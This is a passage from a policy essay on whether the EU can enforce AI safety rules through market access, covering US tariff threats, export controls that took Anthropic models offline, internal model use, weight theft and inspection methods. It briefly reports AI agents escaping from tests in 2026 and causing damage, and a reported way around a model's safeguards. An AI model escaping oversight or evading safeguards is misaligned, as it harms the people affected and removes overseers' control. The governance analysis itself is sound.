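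The threats grew over the summer. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that American lawmakers had called for a Section 301 investigation into the two EU laws.

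Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, about 0.25% of the $403 billion in revenue that Google's parent, Alphabet, had reported for the previous year. The next day Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe. The Commission defended the fine as protecting consumers and smaller businesses.

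Even supporters of retaliation agreed that the threats had not changed European policy. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) complained that EU policymakers "either don't listen or don't care", and predicted selective retaliation rather than blanket tariffs. In November, USTR made Section 301 findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (USTR 2026).

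The EU held firm on its digital laws after giving way on the UTPR, possibly because the digital laws have active supporters in Europe, such as app makers and booking sites that compete with the big platforms. The UTPR had raised almost no money when governments gave it up, so few people had anything to lose. A safety floor would benefit nearly everyone a little, so it would be popular in principle, but few businesses would have a strong reason to defend it.

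These disputes were also about competition, online content and tax. An American government might object less to a safety rule, particularly if its own voters wanted something similar. It might object more if it regarded the leading models as a military asset. If the AI Office brought proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, that would be the first serious test.

#### Access as a means of retaliation

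The home state can also withdraw the model. The US export control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) says this happened three days after Fable 5's public release. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic’s EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk*.

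The US government cited a reported way around the model's safeguards as the reason for the order, which was not a response to European regulation. But the order showed that Washington could cut off Europe's access within days. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European law.

M may therefore lose the model even if it never enforces anything, so restraint does not secure A. But if M does enforce the floor, the home state can quickly punish it, and M could lose access even after the developer has agreed to comply.

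European officials had already spent the spring asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco in late May to ask in person. Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its own new model (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

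Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution created a bottleneck and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). A government that badly wants a model for its own cyberdefence will find it hard to threaten the developer with exclusion from its market. But a Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, it would ensure access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed".

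### Risks that market access does not reach

Even if every market state enforced the floor, closing their markets could only prevent sales. A European ban would not have stopped the AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, because they did their damage before or without any sale.

CEPS reports that Anthropic considered the cybersecurity risks of its Mythos model too severe for a public release. Regulators cannot put much pressure on a developer by threatening to ban a model it has already decided not to sell. Anthropic and its chosen partners could still use Mythos, however.

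A public model and a restricted one can also differ only in their safeguards. According to Sacra, this is true of the later Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share the same underlying model. If M tests only the version on sale, it learns how well the safeguards work but may not see what the model can do without them.

Developers increasingly use their models for their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours and helped find an enzyme system of unknown function. Work like this can have serious consequences without involving a customer, which leaves a market state with nothing to forbid.

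This internal use may become the most important part of the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to develop better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Mowshowitz also finds that the company does not intend to slow down alone. If that reading is right, a developer could accept losing a foreign market in order to close the loop before its rivals.

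Market states still have some indirect influence, because internal research needs money and much of it comes from customers, but that influence would work slowly. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $70 billion of computing commitments due within a year. Losing its European sales would hurt the company but would not soon stop its research.

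Stolen models are another gap. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. Trager and colleagues warned in 2023 that thieves might copy proprietary systems. A thief does not need permission to sell in M. M can punish the developer afterwards for poor security, but this does not recover the weights. M also remains exposed to theft if the developer leaves M's market instead of improving its security.

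A state also cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Other companies may have built products on it. The American company Cursor, for example, based its Composer 2.5 coding model on an earlier Kimi model. A ban would have to cover modified versions under other names, and regulators would need a way to recognise them.

### Making access depend on conduct everywhere

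Supporters of market access have a good reply to much of this. If M applies its condition to the developer as a whole, a developer that wants to sell a safe model in M also has a reason to safeguard a dangerous one that it uses only in H.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* describes a version of this idea. To get market access, a developer would need to keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how it trains, tests, evaluates and monitors its models. Other countries would recognise a passport that met a common standard, so the developer would not have to repeat the process in each market.

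The reply works for training, internal models and theft, because the developer can change its conduct in all three. It is much weaker for weights that are already public, and it does not work for developers that want no customers in M.

A wider condition would also change the earlier calculation. If covering internal models raised B from 10 to 20, M would need only a 64% chance of compliance, down from 80%. But the developer would have to do more and reveal more secrets, so the actual chance of compliance would fall too. The home state would probably object more strongly to inspecting its laboratories than to testing a product, which would raise R.

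#### What checking would take

M would first need a complete list of the developer's models. The developer could leave one out, so inspectors would have to check the list against independent evidence, such as data centre records and computing bills. A large training run is hard to hide from inspectors who have all of those records, but a small run that adapts an existing model is much easier to miss.

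Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, research software for proving that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The developer commits to one model in advance, and a mathematical proof later links each answer to it. A regulator could use such proofs to detect a developer that submitted a safe model for testing but ran a different one. But the proofs would not show that the developer had no other models, and Anthropic describes the software as intermediate research that it has no plans to deploy.

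Inspectors could also learn little from records and proofs about how people and agents behave inside the company. To find out, they would need to repeatedly review activity logs and incident reports, speak to staff and examine security on site. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept outside evaluators who work inside the company. If other developers did the same, M could rely on those evaluators' reports, provided that M had some say in who they were and what they could publish.

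Few regulators could do this work themselves. Hacker and colleagues put the AI Office's planned budget at €46.5 million and that of Britain's AI institute at €116 million. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Regulators do not have to match that spending, but they would have to hire and keep people whom the developers also want.

Even with enough money, foreign inspectors can enter a laboratory in H only if H allows it, and H may consider the model too sensitive. An export control order like the one from June 2026 could keep them away from a model even if its developer had invited them.

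A deployment-market state could treat missing evidence as a failure to meet the floor, much as the EU applies default emission values to steelworks that supply no verified figures. This works if the developer chose to withhold the evidence, because it can regain market access by cooperating. If the developer's home state forbids it to cooperate, the chance of compliance falls to zero, and the market state would lose access to the model without making anyone safer.
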